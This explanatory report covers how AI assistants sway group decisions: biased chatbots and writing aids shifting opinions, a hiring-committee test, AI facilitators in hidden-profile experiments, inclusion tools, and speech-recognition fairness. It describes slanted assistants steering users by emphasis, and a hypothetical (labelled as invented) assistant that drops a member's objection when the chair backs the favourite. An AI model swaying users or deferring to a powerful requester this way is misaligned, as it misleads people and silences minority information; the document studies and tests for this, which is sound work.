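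These shifts followed an average of only five exchanges. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or equality. An assistant could sway Danuta this way without stating anything false, by discussing the favourite's test results at length and mentioning his unfinished projects in half a sentence. In a second task, about obscure political topics, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support.

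People can also pick up a bias from an AI that helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

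*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed the effect on attitudes in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. According to the abstract, reprinted by beSpacific, the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did.

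If Colin has the assistant draft the case for the favourite, he may end up more convinced. A full draft could have a larger effect than a few suggested words, since *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which longer suggestions seemed to influence opinions more.

Slanted suggestions can also offset an existing bias. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago, Mina Lee, Alicia Liu and Xuechunzi Bai had 672 people use an autocomplete tool to evaluate two closely matched applicants, Jennifer and John. When the suggestions for both were neutral, participants recommended a lower salary for Jennifer. When the tool suggested phrases about her competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", the gap largely disappeared, but participants were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. The suggestions for John stayed neutral, so a firm that copied this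 approach would have to decide whether it could defend treating applicants differently to make salaries fairer.

### Warnings, training and knowledge of AI

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the later writing-assistant experiments, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after they used the assistant, and "nothing helped". Most participants had not noticed the slant, but noticing it might not have protected them. In the budget study, about 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it influenced these people less. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

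Evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI reduces its influence. Fisher and colleagues found a weaker effect among Democrats who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average, but only for some topics, and they found only marginal signs of the same pattern in the budget task. People who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. In the résumé experiment, neither familiarity with AI in hiring nor experience of hiring people made a detectable difference. Participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant still followed them in some conditions.

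Bias training has weaker support than the publicity suggests. University of Washington (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas such as high status. The paper found that the order of the tasks mattered overall, but it found no significant difference in any direct comparison between people who took the test first and those who took it later. The trend also did not always help minority candidates, as participants who took the test first were about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

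Asking the assistant to explain itself may not protect people either. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments in which people chose traits to describe men and women after seeing an AI's choices. Slanted choices strengthened or reversed the participants' stereotypes, and the effect was about as large with a short written justification from ChatGPT as without one. Switching the assistant off may not undo its influence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people in a simulated diagnosis task kept making a biased system's errors after they stopped receiving its advice.

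### When a group receives the suggestion

These experiments tested people working alone, and a committee might catch a slant that one person would miss. The evidence from groups is mixed. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which an AI with nominally equal standing played little part in the group's decisions because it handled social cues badly, and others in which groups relied on AI too much. Both could happen in the same committee, since members might ignore a suggestion that contradicts them and treat one that agrees with them as confirmation.

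More AI opinions can make the problem worse. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from panels of AI advisers and switched to the panel's answer most often when the advisers all agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, and people kept more of their own correct answers. If Colin, Ruth and Hal each consult the same assistant before the meeting and get the same recommendation, they may count it as three opinions when it is closer to one.

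### An AI that voices a minority member's objection

One dissenting voice can help, and an assistant could supply it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. The groups used text chat to discuss whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The junior believed their pay would be affected by the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount.

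Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an assistant built on GPT-4o questioned the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The table gives the juniors' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

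| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it. Interviews suggest two reasons. Seniors thought the objections came from a machine and discounted them ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), while the junior watched their argument fail. Juniors also had to wait for the assistant's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. The paper reports that juniors took part more, but the evidence is weak. They typed more characters but did not send more messages, and the increase in characters was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

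Juniors were more satisfied when the assistant made only its own counterarguments. One said the objections made them feel less conspicuous. But the decisions changed little, and overall about 80% matched what the seniors wanted. Only 12 juniors experienced each kind of assistant, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The juniors had a different preference from the seniors, whereas Danuta has information that nobody else has. If the assistant rewrote her objection as "Has the group considered whether he finishes projects?", it would remove the former manager's account, which is what makes the objection persuasive. Keeping that account would reveal who sent the objection, since only she made the call. The assistant should instead ask her privately whether she wants to raise it under her own name.

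Angel Hwang told The Debrief that an AI teammate with a female voice encouraged women who were outnumbered in their teams to contribute more ideas. The benefit was limited for participants who had experienced severe marginalisation in their lives.

### A test with varied cases

A team can test its assistant on one of its own decisions. For the hiring committee, the checker writes a request that includes both finalists' files, Danuta's account of her phone call, and a note that nobody has spoken to the second referee yet. The assistant may recommend the favourite, the other finalist, or waiting for the referee. Without the third option, the test could not show whether the assistant gives any weight to Danuta's objection.

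The checker then varies three details. They swap the finalists' names, say Adam Clarke and Adeel Khan, between the two files. They also swap the order of the files. Colin states either no preference, a preference for the favourite, or a preference for the other finalist. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of the request. The checker runs each version ten times, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

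Next, the checker pairs answers to requests that differ in only one detail and counts how often the recommendation changes. It counts as a change if the assistant recommends a different file or switches between appointing someone and waiting. Pairs of answers to identical requests show how often the recommendation changes by chance. These results are invented.

| Difference between the two requests | Pairs | Changed recommendations |
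|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 11 (18%) |
| Finalists' names exchanged | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Order of the files reversed | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Colin prefers the favourite, or states no preference | 40 | 33 (83%) |
| Colin prefers the other finalist, or states no preference | 40 | 6 (15%) |

Names and order changed the recommendation about as often as repeating the same request did, but Colin's support for the favourite changed it far more often. The checker should also look at the direction of the changes. Suppose that in 32 of the 33 changed pairs the assistant recommended waiting when Colin stated no preference, and appointing the favourite when Colin backed him. The assistant would then be dropping Danuta's objection because the chair disagreed with it. The simplest remedy is for Colin to leave his opinion out of the request and for the firm to put a neutral question in a shared template.

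Colin's support for the other finalist had no such effect, perhaps because the evidence for waiting outweighed it. If the request includes the transcript, the assistant might instead be siding with the majority. To find out, the checker can rewrite the discussion so that four members support the other finalist, keep the facts the same, and rerun the test. A version that begins "Maybe we could work out together who to appoint?" would test the effect of hedged wording.

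If the assistant nearly always recommends waiting, the test could easily miss a preference between the names. The checker should repeat the name comparison without the telephone call and with two equally strong files, much as Wilson and colleagues matched their candidates. As with the summaries, one case isn't enough, so the checker should repeat the whole test on a few dozen past decisions.

Counting changes cannot detect a slant that is the same in every version. If the assistant always marks down a gap in employment, it will do so whichever name is on the file. To notice this, each member should write down their own ranking before seeing the assistant's, and then compare the two. The assistant may still influence them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy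 or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed. But written rankings would at least let the committee see who changed their mind after reading the recommendation, and ask them why.

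## Deciding whether an AI should facilitate the discussion

An assistant can also try to improve a decision without recommending anyone. An AI facilitator is a language model that steers a discussion by summarising it, inviting quiet members to speak or raising objections. In the hiring committee, it might ask before the vote whether anyone has information about the finalists that the others lack. This avoids an openly slanted recommendation, but the facilitator could still favour somebody through whom it invites to speak and what it questions. The case for using one depends on how well the group would do without it, and groups often do badly when each member has different information.

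### The hidden profile task

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden profile task, in which a group finds the best option only if members share facts that only they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which three people choose a new professor. Each candidate has ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three people see the same four attributes, and each also sees two that the others don't. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person can see.

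| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four attributes everyone sees | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything participant 1 sees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything participant 2 sees | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Everything participant 3 sees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A is the right choice, but only participant 1 favours A at the start. If the group discusses only the attributes they all know, C looks best. Sharing some of the private ratings can also mislead the group. Once participant 2 mentions B's two private exceptional ratings, participant 1 counts three exceptional ratings each for A and B, and no longer has a reason to prefer A. Participant 2 is the hardest to persuade, because she needs to hear all three of the exceptional ratings for A that the others hold.

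Arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose each of the five members of the hiring committee has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all five know then has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of being mentioned, while a fact only Danuta knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support their existing preference and discount facts that don't. Some leave the effort to others or are nervous about speaking, and groups often settle on an early favourite.

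Danuta's position is easier in one respect, because she knows nobody else has heard about her phone call, whereas people in these experiments often have to guess which of their facts are new to the others.

### A facilitator that posted every 90 seconds

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, recruited 1,475 people in the United States and formed 281 groups. The five members of each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. If a favourable fact counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and Myloria scored 2. But each member's own facts gave Myloria 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five had reason to favour Myloria at the start.

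The experimenters randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a single opening message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators had no special training. Both they and GPT-4o had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

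| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than unaided groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, although they sent about as many messages. One likely reason is that GPT-4o called on people by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. The increase in the number of groups where everyone contributed is less certain than the increase in facts, because it came from an exploratory comparison and the difference across the four conditions was only just significant (p = 0.044).

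The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups with GPT-4o chose the best city 23% of the time and unaided groups 31%, a difference that could easily be chance. In most groups with GPT-4o, members had mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron as the best city (middle row of the table), but few groups chose it. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that it took nearly two points in Eldoron's favour to offset one in Myloria's. This is only an association, but it fits with people sticking to their first preference. Danuta's colleagues could likewise hear about her telephone call and still give it too little weight.

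Participants rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, but somewhat more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators' messages. Some participants said that being called on reminded them to share more, but one felt "singled out".

### A facilitator that waited for a reason to post

In November 2026, Córdova and colleagues reported better results with the professor task. They randomly assigned 138 groups (414 people) to three conditions of 46 groups each. One condition had no facilitator, one had a shared facilitator that posted to everyone, and one gave each member a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw.

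Each time someone posted, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative to the option the group was starting to favour. If the highest score exceeded 70, GPT-5 wrote the corresponding message. If anyone posted while it was writing, the system discarded the message and started again. GPT-5 received no ratings except those that people mentioned in the chat.

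All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 26 of the 46 groups (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one.

More equal participation doesn't explain the gain. The Gini coefficient for the number of words people wrote, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount, was about 0.19 in all three conditions. A group whose members wrote 40, 70 and 100 words would have the same score. Participation was fairly even to begin with, so the nudges had little to correct. The nudges also reached only 22% of participants who had a private facilitator and 59% of those who had a shared one, whereas nearly everyone saw a summary. The experimenters did not test the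 three kinds of message separately, so we can't tell which of them helped.

### Better information or more agreement

A group that voted two to one for the right candidate counted as a failure, so anything that made members agree could raise the success rate. Both kinds of facilitator made groups agree more often. The numbers in this table can be calculated from the paper's odds ratios for unanimous votes.

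| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with a private one and 68% with a shared one. Groups with a facilitator agreed much more often, but their agreements were only slightly more likely to be right, and they made more unanimous mistakes.

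With private facilitators, 14 fewer groups split their votes, 11 more chose the right candidate and three more chose a wrong one. If the extra agreements had been random, only about five of the 14 would have been correct, so the facilitators did not simply push groups towards an arbitrary candidate. But many of the unaided groups that split may already have had two votes for the right candidate. The paper does not report majority votes, so the gain under majority rule could be much smaller.

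The paper's supplement has a more direct test of whether the groups had better information. For each group, the researchers counted how many members could see that A had the most exceptional ratings from their own information and everything mentioned in the chat. The next table shows how many groups with each count voted unanimously for A.

| Members who could see that A was best | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
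|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

The unaided groups' success rates give a rough estimate of how much the extra information was worth. If the groups with a shared facilitator had succeeded at those rates, the number of correct groups would have been

5 × 1/8 + 18 × 5/20 + 4 × 0/3 + 19 × 9/15 = 16.5.

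The unaided groups had 15 successes and the groups with a shared facilitator had 26. By this estimate, better information accounts for only about 1.5 of the 11 extra successes. The same calculation for groups with private facilitators gives 14.7 successes, slightly fewer than the unaided groups had, so better information accounts for none of their gain. Some numbers in the table are very small, and the count missed vague but useful remarks such as "A is exceptional in three areas". Even so, most of the gain seems to have come from what groups did with their information.

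That could be a benefit. A summary of each candidate's ratings makes it easier to see who is ahead, and Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private facilitator may help people take unwelcome facts seriously. But it could also be pressure to agree. Participants knew they would each earn a bonus for a unanimous correct vote, so agreeing was part of the task. In a hiring committee, the same pressure could lead Danuta to drop her objection.

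### Why the two experiments may disagree

Starting preferences probably mattered. In the city experiment, all five members of each group had reason to prefer the same wrong option, so the discussion began with apparent agreement. In the professor experiment, the three members' information pointed to three different candidates, one of whom was the right choice. The city groups also had to combine information from five people rather than three.

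In the professor task, participants had a clear rule for identifying the best candidate and could earn a bonus for finding that person. In the city task, they earned a flat fee and had to judge for themselves how much high humidity matters to a sporting event. Success required a unanimous vote in the professor task and a majority vote in the city task.

The facilitators also behaved differently. GPT-4o posted on a schedule and concentrated on collecting facts, while GPT-5 posted when it rated a message as useful and argued against early agreement. The instructions for the shared version of GPT-5 also listed which attributes each member held privately, so it could ask the right person about funding without having the ratings themselves. A real assistant would have no such list, and nothing would prompt it to ask Danuta about a telephone call it had no record of.

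No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most. The hiring committee is more like the city experiment, because four of its five members start with the same favourite. The 24-point gain in the professor experiment is probably too optimistic a forecast for it. A trial is still reasonable where a group has no facilitator, especially if the AI questions early agreement as well as collecting facts.

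### Who benefits

Neither team reported whether the benefits differed by gender, accent or status. Alsobay and colleagues gave members colours as names, such as "Blue" and "Pink", to avoid the associations that human names carry. Córdova and colleagues recorded gender and ethnicity but did not report results by group. Both experiments used text chat between strangers, so they could not test the effects of accents, bad connections or having a boss present. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on online deliberation, found that few studies of automated facilitation dealt with gender.

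An average improvement could hide unequal effects. In a spoken meeting, an AI facilitator depends on the transcript, which may credit Danuta's words to Ruth. The assistant could then invite Danuta to speak, as though she had been silent, just after she has finished. Members whom the software often mishears or misnames would get more of these embarrassing invitations, and the facts they shared would be missing from the running summary.

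The closest evidence on status is an experiment by Lee and colleagues with groups of one junior and three seniors. The juniors liked it when the AI raised its own objections, but decisions still mostly followed the seniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports higher satisfaction, particularly among minority members. Its 48 participants, in 12 groups with the same makeup, exactly match one half of the later Lee experiment, so it may describe the same sessions and should not count as separate confirmation.

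### Tools designed to include quiet members

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a "virtual co-host" designed specifically to make participation in video calls fairer. The co-host measured how long each person spoke and privately asked those who had spoken less than average whether they felt able to express themselves. If someone reported a problem, it sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times. If the problem was another member's behaviour, it also messaged whoever had spoken most.

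The experimenters tested the co-host with 68 participants in 12 groups, seven of which had it. People generally liked it, and the groups that had it rated their meetings better for communication and freedom from status pressure. But hosts and talkative members mostly behaved as before. One host, who did 69% of the talking, argued that a quiet member would have spoken up if they had anything to say. Two of the three talkative members interviewed had missed every message from the co-host. Groups whose co-host never sent any advice gave similarly good ratings, so its presence or its questions seem to have been enough to improve the ratings. A firm that relied on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that its meetings had become more inclusive.

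A later system put more pressure on people to change. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Emily that collected feedback after one meeting and passed it on anonymously before the next. Emily then asked each person to set a goal, such as letting others speak more, and to recall a time when they had failed to meet it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure, which relies on the discomfort people feel when they notice that their behaviour doesn't match their values.

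In a laboratory study of 28 people in seven groups, participants said that Emily had influenced them, and they rated the meeting with Emily's coaching better on four of five measures. The abstract states that speaking times became more balanced, but neither test of this was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and 0.15). The coached meeting always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement in ratings.

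The team then tried Emily with ten people at a consulting firm over three weeks. Meeting ratings did not measurably improve. Only four of the ten gave feedback, compared with 20 of 28 in the laboratory, and only one of the four offered substantive criticism. Staff were rushing between meetings, and one admitted that the first goal they gave was "get things done". Junior employees saw the appeal of criticising a manager through a chatbot, but senior ones worried that people would stop learning to give criticism face to face. Most of the meetings had only two people, so the study is weak evidence about larger groups.

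The largest use in real discussions is on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which hosts video discussions of public policy. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025, usually in groups of eight to 15. The software runs a speaking queue, limits long speeches and privately prompts people who have been quiet, while human supervisors deal with reports of abuse. No AI character acts as moderator. In early tests, participants preferred a queue whose order they could see to a slightly more equitable one that was harder to understand.

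Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This suggests that software can do much of a moderator's job in a structured discussion, but similar shifts don't show that everyone had an equal chance to influence the others.

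### Private or public messages

Groups in the professor experiment did equally well with private and shared facilitators, with 26 correct in each condition. But participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that the private ones gave members different messages. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private nudges worked better than public ones but seemed less transparent.

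Whether the assistant should send a message publicly or privately probably depends on what the message is for. A public invitation to speak can embarrass a quiet member, and *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI prompts that remind people of a meeting's goals, found that staff in hierarchical meetings feared judgement from public prompts. Summaries and objections are better made public, because everyone needs the same information and should be able to correct it. The hiring committee's assistant could privately invite Danuta to speak and post its summaries publicly. Members should know beforehand that it sends private invitations, so that nobody mistakes them for secret advice.

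Getting a talkative member to speak less is harder. The virtual co-host's private messages had little effect, and Houtti and colleagues suspect that an AI exerts too little social pressure on its own. They cite earlier research in which talkative people spoke less when everyone could see the speaking times, but their own participants thought a public display would be uncomfortable, and one predicted that everybody would talk less. For the committee, a rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice would be less awkward than a public chart of Colin's speaking time.

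### When to step in

The simplest trigger for a prompt is a member's silence. The Stanford platform prompts members who have not spoken for three minutes, according to *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024). In a five-person meeting, it is often normal for someone to be quiet that long, so a firm might want a longer interval.

The virtual co-host began asking questions after eight minutes if someone other than the host had spoken for less than half or more than twice the average time. Otherwise it waited until halfway through the meeting. In the hiring committee, the four members other than Colin spoke for nine minutes on average. Half of that is four and a half minutes, which puts Danuta, who spoke for three minutes, below the threshold but not Bea, who spoke for six.

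But speaking time can't show whether a person wants to speak. One participant in the co-host study had said almost nothing for more than eight minutes and was content. A yes-or-no question can distinguish such a person from someone who keeps being interrupted. Almost all the quiet members interviewed preferred the co-host to ask before it acted, even if it could read their feelings perfectly. They had less patience for longer questions. Of the 17 people the co-host asked, 14 answered at least one question, but only seven answered all three, and just one of them wrote advice for the host.

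When a group is making a decision, the content of the discussion matters more than elapsed time in choosing when to intervene. GPT-5 was instructed to raise the score for an objection when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and to lower it if they already disagreed or had just received an objection. A hiring committee could also ask each member before every vote what they know that the others may not. It should ask before anyone announces a preference, because Córdova and colleagues cite research in which groups made worse decisions when members knew one another's preferences.

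### Who can switch it off

If only Colin controls the assistant, he can silence it when it questions his preferred option, but letting any member stop it for everyone gives the majority the same power. *Are We On Track?* suggests taking input from all members but having an accountable person, such as the organiser, decide whether the group should pause and reflect. It also warns that a vote could overlook minority views.

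A workable compromise separates private messages from public ones. Each member should be able to turn off messages to themselves without anyone else knowing. The group can agree before the meeting which public messages the assistant will post. If the chair switches them off during the discussion, the minutes should record when. Colin should not receive a chart of speaking times that he could use in staff appraisals. Most participants in the co-host study trusted the host with such a chart, but one pointed out that a hostile boss could use it against somebody.

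### Testing the invitations

A firm can test private invitations by randomly skipping some of them, as the Stanford platform does with about 15% of its prompts. Suppose the assistant identifies 200 occasions when a member has gone quiet, sends 170 invitations and skips 30. Members speak within two minutes after 68 of the 170 invitations (40%) and on nine of the 30 skipped occasions (30%). The invitations would appear to add only ten percentage points, because many of the members who spoke after an invitation would have spoken anyway.

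With only 30 skipped invitations, a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. The firm should therefore skip a larger share during a trial, perhaps half, and combine results from many meetings. It can then compare the effect on remote and office members, or on native and second-language speakers. It should also check whether the people who spoke added new facts, and whether those facts appeared in the group's reasons for its decision.

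## Changing training data and tuning

Inviting someone to speak more often does little good if the transcript garbles what they say or the summary omits it. Users can work around these faults, but removing them usually requires changing the model. A developer can change the examples the model learns from, or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Vendors often describe this work as "diverse training data", which can mean at least four different things.

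| What the developer adds | What it could repair | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| More speakers and dialects | Misheard words | Omissions from the summary |
| More kinds of meetings | Errors caused by overlapping speech, distant microphones or unfamiliar agendas | Any slant that the example summaries share |
| Balanced or swapped examples | Different treatment of the same words under another name or dialect | Faults that affect everybody |
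| Raters from varied backgrounds | Answers that suit only one group's taste | Errors that raters can't notice, such as a missing objection |

Adding more accents to the training audio, for example, won't stop a summariser from skipping the middle of a meeting. The case for adding more kinds of meetings rests mainly on a mismatch that Lin and colleagues describe, in which a system trained on people reading aloud has to process spontaneous speech. The experiments below tested the other three changes more directly, though they only partly tested the change to raters.

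### More speakers and dialects

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two of Meta's speech recognisers on voice commands from 593 people in the United States. The first was trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video, and the second on more than 2 million hours, mostly transcribed by larger models. The error rate fell from 14.2% with the first to 4.9% with the second for Black speakers, and from 6.3% to 4.0% for white speakers. The first recogniser's error rate was two points lower for non-native speakers than for native speakers, and this gap almost vanished with the second.

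The second recogniser also had nearly six times as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of size. The richest speakers' error rate was still 38% below that of the worst-served income group with the second recogniser, compared with 31% below with the first, although the difference fell from 3.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The top income group had only 41 speakers. Whisper large-v2, which is much bigger than either recogniser, had an error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers on the same commands, so scale alone doesn't ensure equal accuracy.

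Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, closer to Danuta's situation, in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*. They fine-tuned existing recognisers on 40 hours of two-person conversations in 26 varieties of English. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average error across all recordings, so common accents count most. The team compared this with a method that also penalises the error of whichever accent group is doing worst, and adds two smaller penalties meant to stop the model from relying on misleading cues.

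| Model and tuning | Average error over accents | Gap between best and worst accent, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, before | 58.3% | 114.0 |
| Whisper large, ordinary tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 |
| Whisper large, combined method | 24.1% | 30.8 |
| SeamlessM4T medium, before | 67.2% | 42.5 |
| SeamlessM4T medium, ordinary tuning | 40.5% | 50.8 |
| SeamlessM4T medium, combined method | 29.0% | 29.0 |

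With Whisper large, ordinary tuning produced nearly all the improvement, and the fairness penalties slightly widened the remaining gap. With SeamlessM4T, a Meta model, ordinary tuning lowered the average error but widened the gap, and only the combined method improved both. Results for other model sizes were also mixed. On Whisper base, the combined method had the lowest average error but a gap of 59.8 points, compared with 47.9 for ordinary tuning.

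The 114-point gap in the first row is possible only if the software made more errors than there were words for at least one accent, which usually means it invented or repeated long stretches of text. Tuning may have helped mainly by stopping this. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, so the gains could be smaller with other microphones and topics. Swain and colleagues did not report whether the tuned models got worse at other kinds of speech.

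Tuning that doesn't target a particular group can help the best-served speakers most. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The average error rate fell from 21.6% to 17.7%, and every group benefited, but the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

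New recordings also need accurate transcripts. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 papers, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) warn that annotators who don't know a dialect may mislabel its forms. A model trained on those transcripts would learn the annotators' mistakes, and a test that used the same annotators would count those mistakes as correct.

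### Whether the disparity has a floor

Removing a speaker's identity is harder in audio than in text. A checker can delete "she" from a transcript, but Lin and colleagues point out that the same sound waves carry both the words and the speaker's accent, so crude attempts to remove the accent can damage the words. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi formulated a version of this problem mathematically.

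A speech model converts each clip into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Some directions in this space of numbers vary with what a person says, and others vary with whose voice it is. If the two sets of directions overlap, a program that reads the content also picks up some of the voice. Shamsaie and Modarressi measure the overlap with Λ, the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. They then prove that, for simple programs that compute a weighted sum of the numbers,

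average squared disparity ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

Disparity is the difference between the program's average outputs for two groups who say the same things. ρ² is the share of the program's weighting that lies in the content directions, δ is the distance between the groups' average voices, and m is the number of directions in each set, here eight. For Whisper large-v3, the overlap Λ was 0.51. If ρ and δ are both 1, the average squared disparity is at least 0.51/8, or about 0.064, so a typical disparity is at least about 0.25. This minimum would be zero only if Λ were zero.

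This is an average over many possible programs, and a well-chosen one could do better. A second result covers single programs, but it assumes that the groups differ along exactly the voice direction that overlaps most with content. If ℓ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and its closest content direction, and ρ is now the cosine between the program's weights and that content direction, then

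disparity ≥ δ × (ρℓ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(1 − ℓ²))

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With ρ at 0.9 and Whisper's ℓ of 0.74, the floor is 0.37δ.

The floor applies to a particular representation, and a developer can lower it by changing that representation, so the claim does not rule out fair speech recognition. The proofs also cover only weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, whereas real recognisers process those numbers in more complicated ways. Across ten models, Λ closely tracked the measured disparity (a correlation of 0.93). Shamsaie and Modarressi deny that this is circular, but Λ and the disparity are both calculated from the geometry of the same representations, and neither is a measure of how many words are misheard.

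Their repair, ORCA, is a small add-on that leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It learns to separate what someone says, whose voice it is and how expressively they speak, with a penalty for overlap between the three. Every training batch contains all 24 synthetic voices in equal numbers. On Whisper, ORCA cut Λ from 0.51 to 0.11 and ℓ from 0.74 to 0.37, low enough that the second floor disappears in the example above.

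The better evidence comes from real speech. The team attached a simple recogniser to another model, WavLM, and tested it on the same collection of accents that Swain and colleagues used. ORCA lowered the error rate from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served, so the gap shrank from 12.6 points to 8.6 and no accent lost accuracy. Without the overlap penalty, the gap still shrank to 10.4 points. By this comparison, the penalty accounts for a little under half of the fairness gain, although the paper attributes the gain to it.

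Firms whose notetakers run on Whisper have so far gained no practical benefit from this work. The team did not change Whisper's transcription process, so its transcripts contained the same errors as before.

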